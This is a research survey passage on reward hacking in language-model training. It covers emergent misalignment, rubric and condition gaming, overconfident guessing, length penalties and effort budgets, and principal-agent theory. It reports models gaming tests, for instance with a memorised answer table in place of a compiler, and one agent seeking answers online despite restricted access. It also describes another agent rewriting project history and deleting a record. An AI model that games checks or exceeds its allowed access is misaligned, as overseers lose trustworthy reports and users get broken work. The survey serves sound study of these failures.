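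Training a model to cheat can also make it more sycophantic. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to exploit coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training for sycophancy raised cheating on code from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. Training on both and rewarding long answers strengthened the effects further. If these habits competed for capacity, training on all three should have weakened each one.

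The spread to more serious misconduct is less reliable. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's study with publicly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the four models they used (7 to 120 billion parameters) consistently learned to cheat, but wider misconduct appeared only in some models and training runs. Jose and Stastny add that inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit there. Misconduct was rare on most of the tests and the margins of error were wide, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether inoculation works. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o showed no misconduct on the main test after supervised fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking,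 though an internal feature associated with a toxic persona became more active.

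## Does outcome-graded training neglect the unmeasured qualities of the work?

Outcome-graded training can make work worse in ways its checks don't detect. In experiments from October 2026, language models learned to meet more of a request's formal conditions, such as a limit on repeated words, but their answers to the request itself became much worse.

Flaws in a model's work are easier to find than to trace to training. Reviewers can find faults that automatic tests miss, such as poor documentation, but the model may never have learned to document code well. Comparing the same model before and after training can show that a quality declined. To test whether leaving that quality out of the reward caused the decline, researchers can add it to the reward and keep everything else unchanged.

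### Code that passes its tests

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared automatic tests of AI-written code with human review. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent's code passed all the tests in 38 percent of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's code without further work.

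Four of those 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, two had other faults such as being hard to read, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. The agent never saw the tests, so it could not have written code that worked only for the cases they covered.

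The 11 failing attempts had these faults about as often as the four passing ones, except for errors in the code's main job. By the covariance rule, a fault that is equally common in passing and failing outputs should not spread when training favors passing ones. But four passing attempts are far too few to settle this, and they came from a model that had already finished its training.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger review. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change.) Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes that five AI models wrote to address 95 issues from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The maintainers were not told who had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved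 only 68 percent of those.

METR allowed for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. The models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass. Some of the rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to solve the problem, so the tests missed some plain errors as well as bad style.

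Neither review shows what effect training had. METR did not compare the models with earlier versions of themselves, and it doesn't say what their training rewarded. It warns that better instructions might remove many of the faults, and that the models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also in code quality. The gap could therefore arise because training makes the unmeasured qualities of code worse, or because it improves them more slowly than test results.

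### Meeting the conditions without answering the request

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied a simpler kind of work, in which it is easy to see the gap between what is measured and what was requested. The IFBench benchmark adds a condition to an ordinary request, and a program checks only whether the response meets that condition. One request was for an explanation with exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and received full credit. Three language models acting as judges gave this reply an average of 2 out of 10, while DeepSeek's answer to the same request without the condition scored 9.33.

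The model could therefore answer the question, although it might never have learned to both answer well and obey the condition. To see what training does, Yoon and colleagues compared released versions of OLMo 3, a family of open models, from just before and after reinforcement fine-tuning. In all three pairs, the later version met more conditions and gave worse answers. But OLMo's training also included other tasks, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of rewarding the model for meeting conditions.

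Yoon and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, in five configurations, on about 95,000 requests with one to five conditions each. The reward was the share of conditions that a response met. On IFBench, the average success rate rose from 27.0 to 44.9 percent, while the average quality of the answers, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

One task was to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a sound three-sentence explanation that met the condition and scored 7 out of 10. After training, its whole answer was "config", which also met the condition but scored 1. The model had therefore already learned to explain code soundly while meeting such a condition.

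The same pattern appeared more widely. Answer quality fell by an average of 2.05 points when a model met the condition only after training, and by 1.26 points when it met the condition both before and after, even though the earlier answer had already earned full marks. The covariance rule suggests that this happens because short answers pass more reliably. A single word can't break a limit on repetition as a paragraph easily can. Consistent with this, quality fell most for conditions about words, which were hardest for the original models, and answers to those requests became much shorter.

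Yoon and colleagues then tried to put answer quality back into the reward. They began with Bayes' rule, by which the best response y to a request x with a condition c is the one that maximizes

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term concerns whether the response meets the condition, which the program checks. The reward omits the second term, which concerns how plausible the response is as an answer to the request alone. The reference model's probabilities for the response's tokens can provide an estimate of this term.

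The simplest remedy is a bonus that grows with this probability, but it failed badly. The smallest model learned to write long, repetitive answers, which are easy to predict and therefore highly probable. The remedy that worked, CALIF, pays a bonus only within a range. Before training, the reference model writes one response to the request with its conditions and one without them, and the probabilities of these two responses set the lower and upper limits. A response that meets at least one condition earns an extra 0.1 if its probability lies between the limits. If its probability is above the upper limit, it earns nothing at all, even for meeting the conditions. The results for the smallest model, without written reasoning, were:

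| Reward | Success rate (%) | Answer quality (1–10) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Conditions only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Conditions and unlimited bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Conditions and CALIF bonus | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

Across all five configurations, CALIF raised the average success rate to 34.6 percent and kept answer quality at 4.59, slightly above its starting level. The data and other training settings were unchanged, so the reward must explain the difference. A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute. With β at 0.05, it kept the smallest model's answer quality at 3.98, but the success rate rose only to 23.0 percent.

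A developer can also score the missing quality with a second model. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a request for a blog title inside double angle brackets. A model could earn full credit by returning the word "title" in brackets. To earn the reward in their method, a response must pass every check, and a judge model must also find that it does what the user wanted. They tested for such shortcuts with trap requests that played no part in the reward. Adding the judge reduced the share of traps on which the model took the shortcut from 14.5 to 7.6 percent. The remaining failures may occur because the judge sometimes accepts an answer without the requested content, or because the trap requests differ too much from those in training.

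### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A right-or-wrong score also gives a model no credit for admitting that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess on hard exam questions, and argues that common training and testing methods reward guessing.

Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of being right. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess scores 0.3 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right has a higher average score than "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead scored −1, the 30 percent guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and "I don't know" would score higher.

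Another remedy is to have the model state its confidence and score that too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If p is the chance of being right and q is the stated confidence, the average reward for an answer is

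p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². When p is 0.3, claiming complete certainty gives an expected reward of −0.4, while stating 30 percent confidence gives 0.09. Stating confidence equal to p is always best because it makes the second term zero. The remaining p² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model still gains by giving its best answer.

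Some penalties for false confidence lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, the same answer with honest confidence would score about −0.31. A model could instead score 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They also tested it on six datasets it had not trained on. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

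| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA (%) | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets (%) | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, and confidence | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had a calibration error almost exactly equal to its share of wrong answers, which was 37 percent on HotpotQA and 46 percent on the other datasets. A model that claimed near certainty every time would produce this result. The trained model's calibration improved on HotpotQA only because more of its answers were correct. On the other datasets, its accuracy barely changed and its calibration got worse.

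But the original model was also badly overconfident, and its stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Most of the miscalibration seen after training was therefore already present. Comparing the model before and after training would not show whether it could have learned to judge its own answers. It did learn to when training also scored its stated confidence, though its accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.9 percentage points lower. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combination of rewards.

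### Rewards based on checklists

Developers worried about what a measure omits can try to measure more. In medicine or science, where few questions have a single correct answer, they increasingly use a *rubric*, a checklist written for each request. A language model marks which items a response satisfies, and the reward is the share of items satisfied, weighted by importance.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the model then neglects whatever the rubric leaves out. They trained another Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on medical questions, using a grader that agreed with a panel of leading models on 92 percent of rubric items. Judges from the panel preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the original model's responses on 78.4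 percent when they worked without it.

On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The original model scored higher on the three qualities that fell, so the trained model's lower scores were not simply a failure to learn them.

This may be because about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact or a warning, while only about 9 percent depended on the response being accurate or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, responses grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this evidence is correlational, and they trained only one model in each setting.

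More accurate grading helped but did not solve the problem. Overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as a weaker grader and by 0.95 points with the stronger one. This fits Proposition 1, in which even a perfectly accurate record of punctuality gives the contractor no reason to be careful.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by changing the reward while keeping the same rubric dataset and original model. Their reward, FORK, also scores *precision*, the share of a response's sentences that are both factually correct and needed to satisfy the rubric. Sentences that address the same rubric item share the credit for it, so repetition earns no extra credit. The table compares FORK with the standard reward and with a version that adds an item for accuracy and an item for leaving out unnecessary material to every rubric. The last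 two columns compare each trained model's responses with the original model's, first by how often a judge without the rubric preferred them and then by length.

| Reward | Rubric coverage (%) | Precision (%) | Preferred to original (%) | Length relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 1.0 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Rubric with two extra items | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
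| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 1.5 |

The extra items made little difference, probably because a model can miss them and gain more points on other items. Suppose a rubric has 20 items to cover and one for avoiding unnecessary material, all with equal weight. A concise answer that covers 10 items and gets the point for avoiding unnecessary material scores 11 out of 21. A padded answer that misses that point but covers 13 items scores 13.

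FORK combines coverage and precision using their harmonic mean, 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision), which is low if either is low. If the concise answer has a precision of 80 percent and the padded one 30 percent, the concise answer scores higher, at about 0.62 compared with 0.41.

Other work also finds that the way a reward combines its criteria matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that models make up for missing what matters by adding material that nobody asked for. It reports that grouping the existing criteria so that a response must meet every criterion in a group recovered a third of the lost quality. Having the judge give one overall score for the whole list recovered nearly 40 percent. Neither change altered the content of the criteria, so omissions from the rubric can't explain all of the lost quality.

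The damage may also take time to appear. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that an independent measure of quality first rises with the rubric score, then declines while the rubric score keeps improving. The recommendation system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model shows the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* proposes ignoring a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to rely on a fixed template.

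These models learned to write whatever length scored well, and were not neglecting quality to save effort. The standard rubric reward made responses almost four times as long, while the reward for meeting conditions produced one-word answers.

Coverage and precision also did not compete much, unlike the contractor's two tasks. When Ryu and colleagues gave coverage slightly more weight in FORK, the model covered 35.8 percent of the rubric, as much as with the standard reward, but its precision was 49.0 percent instead of 25.5, so the padding had not been necessary for that coverage. Meeting IFBench's conditions did seem to compete with answering well, since more than half of the gain in the success rate was lost with CALIF. But some of the lost successes were answers like "config", so the two probably conflict less than that loss suggests.

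## Do limits on computation at run time recreate the trade-off?

A model answers a request within a token budget, so tokens used on one part of the answer are not available for another. The budget could therefore create the same trade-off as the contractor's eight hours. A model short of tokens would use them on the parts of the answer that raise its score and neglect the rest, even though it doesn't tire and has enough capacity to do both.

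If this explanation is right, larger budgets should reduce neglect. The explanation also applies only when the budget is tight, but the model that Yoon and colleagues trained had not run out of tokens when it explained a piece of code with the single word "config".

### A fixed budget and unevaluated qualities

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI systems, with a fixed budget in place of a cost of effort. An output has N qualities, and the evaluation covers K of them. The agent divides a budget B among the qualities. Spending eᵢ on quality i produces gᵢ(eᵢ) of it, with diminishing returns. The principal wants to maximize the sum of wᵢgᵢ(eᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight the principal gives quality i.

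The agent behaves as if it used different weights:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for an evaluated quality
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unevaluated quality

Here rᵢ is the reward for quality i, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The closer λ is to 1, the more the agent follows the reward rather than the principal's values.

For example, suppose two qualities each have a true weight of 1, only the first earns a reward, also of 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent's weights are then 1 and 0.5. If g(e) = 2√e for both qualities, the agent does best by dividing its budget in proportion to the squares of these weights. It puts 80 percent into the first quality and 20 percent into the second, while the principal would split the budget equally.

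Wang and Huang prove that the agent gives unevaluated qualities less than the principal would, as long as every quality gets something. The agent's weight on an unevaluated quality is 1 − λ times the principal's, and the multiple is higher for an evaluated quality. At the agent's best division of the budget, the last unit spent on each quality adds the same weighted amount. If an unevaluated quality received at least as much as the principal would give it, keeping these returns equal would require giving every evaluated quality more than the principal would and no other quality less, which would exceed the budget.

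The proof is sound, but it assumes that each unit of the budget serves only one quality, which doesn't follow from computation being finite. A clear variable name can make a program easier to read without using more tokens than an obscure one. Wang and Huang acknowledge that reasoning can improve accuracy and coherence at the same time, so an unevaluated quality may benefit from work on an evaluated one. They argue that this reduces the neglect of the unevaluated quality but doesn't eliminate it. The size of the reduction depends on the cross-effect between the qualities, which their model leaves out. They propose experiments that vary the budget and the evaluation, but report none.

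### The distortion index

Wang and Huang predict what an agent will neglect by dividing the agent's weight on each quality by the principal's. They call this ratio the distortion index and suggest that developers calculate it before releasing a system. Developers could read the reward weights from the reward model, ask experts for the true weights, and estimate λ by comparing behavior with and without evaluation.

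Their Corollary 1(b) states that if all qualities have the same function g, the agent spends more than the ideal amount on any quality whose reward exceeds its true weight. They use this to explain sycophancy, as the result of a reward model that overvalues user satisfaction. But the corollary is false, as an example with g(e) = 2√e and λ = 0.5 shows:

| Quality | True weight | Reward | Agent's weight | Ideal share of budget | Agent's share |
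|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 33% | 12% |
| Second | 1 | 5 | 3 | 33% | 86% |
| Third | 1 | None | 0.5 | 33% | 2% |

The reward for the first quality exceeds its true weight, but its share falls from 33 to 12 percent because the reward for the second quality is much higher. The proof omits the change in what a unit of budget could earn elsewhere. In this example, a quality's share rises only if its distortion index exceeds about 1.87, and the first quality's index is 1.1.

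The corollary's other claim, that the agent underspends on an evaluated quality whose reward is below its true weight, is also false. If the two rewards were 0.9 and 0.2, the first quality would get 60 percent of the budget. The index does correctly show which quality falls furthest below its ideal share in these examples. But to tell whether a model will be too agreeable, a developer would also need to consider the rewards for everything else.

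### Single scores and many tools

One possible remedy is a single score for the whole piece of work. Wang and Huang argue that such a score evaluates only one quality, so K equals 1, because it is only one number. But one number can depend on several qualities. A score that adds up accuracy, clarity and safety rises with all three. In their model, the agent maximizes a single sum, and if every quality's reward equals its true weight, the agent divides the budget exactly as the principal would. A single score does hide which quality was poor, and it may weight the qualities badly.

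Wang and Huang also argue that neglect gets worse as an agent gains tools, such as a web browser or a database. Each tool adds at least one quality, such as whether the agent uses it correctly, and some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent uses them in the right order. With T tools, the number of qualities is at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2

where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. Suppose that α is 0.2 and that developers evaluate one quality per tool. With 10 tools, they cover 10 of 19 qualities. With 100 tools, they cover 100 of 1,090. The covered share eventually approaches zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

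The harm doesn't necessarily keep growing. If the evaluation covered nothing, no reward would distort the agent's choices, and the agent would divide the budget ideally. Suppose all true weights are 1, one quality earns a reward of 1, and λ is 0.5. With g(e) = 2√e, the principal loses 5 percent of the achievable value if there are two qualities, but only 0.5 percent if there are 101, because the reward distorts only a small part of the work. With λ at 0.99, going from two qualities to 101 raises the loss from 29 to 80 percent. Whether more tools make neglect worse therefore depends on λ, which Wang and Huang don't estimate for any real model. They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would begin to degrade the evaluation itself.

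### Models that respond to a stated cost

Wang and Huang's agent has a limit on its work but no cost of effort. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests how language models respond when a helpful action has an explicit cost. In the game, two agents each choose among options whose values they can see, without knowing which option is unsafe. Each agent can look up the other's unsafe option and post a warning. This query costs k, and an agent that makes it also gives up an easy question worth 0.35. If both agents query and then choose correctly, each receives 0.65 − k. If both answer the easy question instead, each receives 0.35, so querying is better for the pair when k is below 0.30.

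OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol queried in 98.9 percent of cases when the query cost, k, was 0.15, in 70.0 percent when it was 0.30, and in 4.4 percent when it was 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8 queried in every case when k was 0 and in 13.3 percent when it was 0.40. Fable 5, another Anthropic model, dropped from 55.6 percent to 5.6 percent by the time k reached 0.15. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also queried less as k rose, but it failed more often to answer in the required format, so its decline is harder to interpret.

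A second experiment isolated the agent's private incentive. Malenfant scripted the partner so that a query always led to success, and varied the share of the team's reward that went to the agent. Querying raised the agent's own payoff only if this share exceeded 0.35 + k. Across nine values of the query cost k, the share at which Sol began querying in most cases was, on average, only 0.013 away from this threshold. Sol never queried when doing so would lower its payoff by 0.05, and always queried when doing so would raise it by 0.05.

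Other models often helped even when doing so lowered their own payoff. Fable queried in 97.9 percent of these decisions, and Opus in 46.3 percent. Both models correctly answered every question about which action had the higher payoff, so they had not misunderstood the payoffs. In some of their written explanations, they acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner from an unsafe choice.

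The cost in these experiments is a number in the instructions. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.40 doesn't change how much computation a query takes, and the command to query is about as short as the command to answer the easy question. Sol's behavior therefore shows that it followed a stated payoff, not that computation is costly to the model.

The other models' behavior doesn't look like a response to a cost of effort either. Opus queried in only 14.8 percent of decisions when it stood to lose 0.05, well below its overall rate for losing decisions, so it must have queried more often at some larger losses. A worker with a real cost of effort would help less as the loss from helping grew. Fable nearly always queried in the second experiment but rarely did in the first once the cost reached 0.15. An experimenter looking for an effort cost would have to keep the stated payoffs fixed and vary how much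 computation the query requires.

The economic theory still made an accurate prediction for Sol. It may work well for systems whose developers write the costs and rewards into the instructions, provided the model tries to maximize its own payoff.

### Training that charges for length

Developers can also put a cost of computation into training. Reasoning models often write far more than a problem needs, so developers may charge them for each token. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form of this *length penalty*:

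- a correct answer earns 1 − γ × its length in tokens
- a wrong answer earns 0

With a length penalty γ of 0.0001 per token, a correct answer of 500 tokens gets a reward of 0.95 and one of 2,000 tokens gets 0.80. If training also includes a KL penalty with β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of the shorter answer relative to the longer one by about 4.5. Without the length penalty, that ratio would not change. A helpful explanation that doesn't affect correctness therefore lowers the reward, much as giving advice slows the contractor down. The length penalty doesn't apply to qualities that need no extra tokens.

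Several developers have built such penalties into the effort settings that users can choose. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, report that Inkling's training penalizes each token, and that Kimi K3 loses reward when it exceeds a token budget. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a harsher rule that penalizes an answer over the maximum length more than a wrong answer.

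*Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty to the reward for correctness often lowers performance. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that generates search queries. Under continued pressure to be brief, the model lost its reasoning faster than it could learn to keep its queries grounded in the input. A short response might mean that the user's intent was obvious or that the model had guessed a popular query, and a length penalty rewards brevity in both cases. If the reward is for an exact length instead, the model can reach it by repeating itself.

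But shortening a model's output doesn't always make something else worse. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that reasoning could shrink by 90 percent and still lead to correct answers. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without a length penalty rapidly lengthened its answers to win reward, while its reasoning stayed about the same length. With the penalty, both grew at a reasonable rate. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), some methods penalize long responses less when the question is hard, and others adjust the penalty to the model's accuracy.

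### What larger budgets should do

In the three-quality example, the unevaluated quality gets 2 percent of the budget however large the budget is. Quadrupling the budget still doubles the amount of every quality, so a larger budget should improve neglected qualities even if it doesn't change the proportions. It should help more if the reward has a ceiling. Once a program passes every test, further work on the tests doesn't increase the reward, so the agent can use its remaining tokens to improve readability without reducing its reward.

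Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, reaches a less reassuring result. In his model, an AI agent divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work, a, and an unauthorized task, b, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and the score from the unauthorized task, and it divides the capacity so that the last unit is worth the same in either use. If the risk of wider losses stays fixed, the fraction of any extra capacity that goes to useful work is

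a / [a + (1 − γ)(b₀ + b)]

Here γ measures how strongly output responds to useful computation, and b₀ affects how quickly the returns to the unauthorized task diminish. The fraction is always between 0 and 1, so extra capacity increases both kinds of work. With the values in one of Pinter's illustrations, about 90 percent of the extra capacity goes to useful work if agents divert little of their capacity, but only 14 percent does if they already divert most of it.

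A tight budget can also prevent diversion altogether. When capacity is scarce, each unit is worth so much in useful work that the agent has no reason to divert any. In the same illustration, agents divert nothing as long as their weight on the unauthorized score is at most 0.020. Doubling their capacity lowers that limit to about 0.011, so an agent with a weight of 0.015 would start to divert capacity if its budget doubled.

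These results depend on the agent valuing the unauthorized score for its own sake. Pinter took his main parameter estimates from the answers of frontier AI models, and those answers are weak evidence about how real agents behave. But his model shows that relaxing a budget can increase misuse as well as useful work.

### What larger budgets do in practice

Sun and colleagues tested eight models at different effort settings, using the same tasks and instructions. In one benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, models repair software whose project history sometimes contains the official repair. GPT-5.6 Sol read that repair on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and on 75.0 percent at "extra high", the second-highest setting.

 

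When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol still tried to look up answers online on 9.1 percent of tasks at low effort and 68.2 percent at extra high effort. Its success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent. Sol had therefore used part of the larger budget to find existing answers, which fits Pinter's prediction better than a simple shortage of tokens does. Low effort may have limited this behavior only because searching takes more steps.

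Larger budgets also led to more checking. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest settings, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. But more checking didn't always protect the qualities that mattered. On one task, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort, while at maximum effort it checked its work more but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it should have preserved.

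None of this behavior resembles that of a worker who saves effort. On tasks that a model could solve at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save computation either. GPT-5.6 Luna, a related OpenAI model, made an average of 21.5 calls per command-line task with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort.

Some evidence fits the idea that small budgets lead to neglect. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to improve learning algorithms, the share of submissions that changed the algorithm itself was 8 percent at the lowest effort setting and 64 percent at the highest. Agents at low effort mostly adjusted simpler things, such as logging and training budgets. *Parthenon Law* (2026) tested agents on ten legal tasks with 545 grading criteria. More effort raised average accuracy, but not steadily, and on a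 few tasks accuracy at the highest setting was less than half its level at medium effort.

These experiments mostly measured success on the task, so they provide little evidence about qualities such as readability. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trains a model to use a requested number of reasoning tokens, chosen at random between 0 and 4,000, and rewards both safety and keeping to that length. A researcher could adapt this method to reward only correct answers, then measure whether an unrewarded quality improves as the requested length increases.

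### Choosing the best of many attempts

Developers can also use a larger computation budget to make several attempts and keep the one with the highest score, but this can make neglect worse. In the earlier programming example, 60 percent of a model's programs were careful, but only half of the passing ones were. If a developer uses four times as much computation to draw four programs and keeps one that passes whenever there is one, the chance that the kept program is careful falls from 60 to 51 percent.

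This kind of selection makes rare shortcuts much more common. Suppose one attempt in a hundred exploits a flaw in the tests and outscores every honest attempt. The chance of ending up with the exploit is 1 percent with one attempt and 63 percent with 100 attempts.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests for whether the features worked together. On a task to build a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, one search produced a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It also produced a table of memorized answers that passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

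Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. The gap between visible and hidden results was larger on bigger projects, which is what we would expect if the agents ran short of computation. But additional search steps didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the gap widened.

Changing the visible tests sometimes helped more. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 to 9 percentage points. The agent could already make the features work together, but the original tests gave it no reason to. On the compiler task, however, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands in closely connected code. Limited ability or computation may matter more on that task.

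Selection can also remove a helpful action that carries a stated penalty. Malenfant used a program that repeatedly rewrote a model's instructions and kept the versions with the best scores. Muse's success rate in the warning game rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, while its query rate fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. The new instructions were to treat the option with the highest visible value as unsafe, which was always correct in the games used for selection. Agents can score up to 1 if they choose correctly without querying, compared with 0.55 if they both query with a penalty of 0.10.

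When Malenfant removed the link between value and safety, Muse's success rate with these instructions fell to 12.5 percent, from 89.1 percent with the original ones. He then changed the selection method so that each set of instructions was tested on matched games that looked identical but had different unsafe options. A query earned credit only if it improved the outcome by more than its cost. With the instructions this method selected, Muse always queried and succeeded, whether or not the visible values revealed the unsafe option.

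## Is reward hacking neglect of unmeasured work or manipulation of the measure?

Reward hacking can be either. Some of it is *distortion*, meaning the agent does real work but divides it among qualities differently from how the principal would. The medical models that padded their answers to satisfy a rubric were mostly doing this, since patients do want complete answers. Other reward hacking is *manipulation*, an action that raises the performance measure and produces nothing the principal values, as when the coding agent submitted a table of memorized results in place of a compiler.

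A developer needs to know whether a model is neglecting unmeasured work or manipulating the measure, because measuring more of the job can fix neglect but does not stop manipulation. The difference also matters for the economic theory. Effort, guilt and the risk of getting caught can deter people from manipulating a measure, but a model in training may face none of these deterrents.

### Two ways for a measure to go wrong

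Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, uses a multitask model to describe performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a version simple enough to solve by hand. The agent takes several actions, in amounts a = (a₁, a₂, …). Each unit of an action adds a fixed amount to the principal's value and a fixed amount to the measure. The lists f and g contain these amounts:

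value = f · a

measure = g · a

The agent's cost of effort is ½|a|², half the sum of its squared actions. The agent in this version is indifferent to risk, so noise does not affect the results below.

If the principal pays a bonus of b for each unit of the measure, the agent does each action up to the point where aᵢ = b × gᵢ. The agent's work therefore has the same proportions as the measure, whatever the principal values. The bonus that leaves the two parties the most to divide is

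b* = f · g / |g|²

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, compares the result with the ideal, in which the principal could choose the actions directly. The share of the ideal surplus that the best bonus achieves is

cos²θ = (f · g)² / (|f|² |g|²)

where θ is the angle between f and g. If the two lists point in the same direction, the share is 100 percent. If they are at right angles, it is zero.

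Suppose the job has two tasks, each worth 1 per unit, and the measure counts only the first. A third action, such as altering the records, raises the measure but is worth nothing.

| What raises the measure | g | Best bonus | Share of ideal surplus | Share if the measure also covers task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Task 1 and manipulation | (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
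| Task 1 and manipulation that is three times as effective | (1, 0, 3) | 0.1 | 5% | 18% |

The first row has only distortion, and measuring the second task removes all of it. In the last row, measuring the second task recovers little because the agent still spends most of its effort on manipulation. Even with the bonus at 0.1, the agent does 0.1 units of useful work and 0.3 of manipulation. If the principal left the bonus at 1, the agent would do one unit of useful work, worth 1, and three units of manipulation, and the total cost of effort would be 5.

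In this model, the agent does not do the second task because nobody pays for it. The first task does not make the second harder, since, as Gibbons points out, the cost function rules out competition between actions for the agent's attention. Effort substitution is therefore only one possible cause of distortion.

Budde shows that the cosine rule is correct only if the actions are independent and equally costly. In his example, the principal values only one action, but the measure counts that action and a second one equally, so the rule gives 50 percent. If the second action lowers the cost of the first, however, some of the second is worth doing anyway, and with the costs he chooses the true share is 75 percent. So a developer who calculated the angle between a reward model and the users' values still wouldn't know how much the difference matters.

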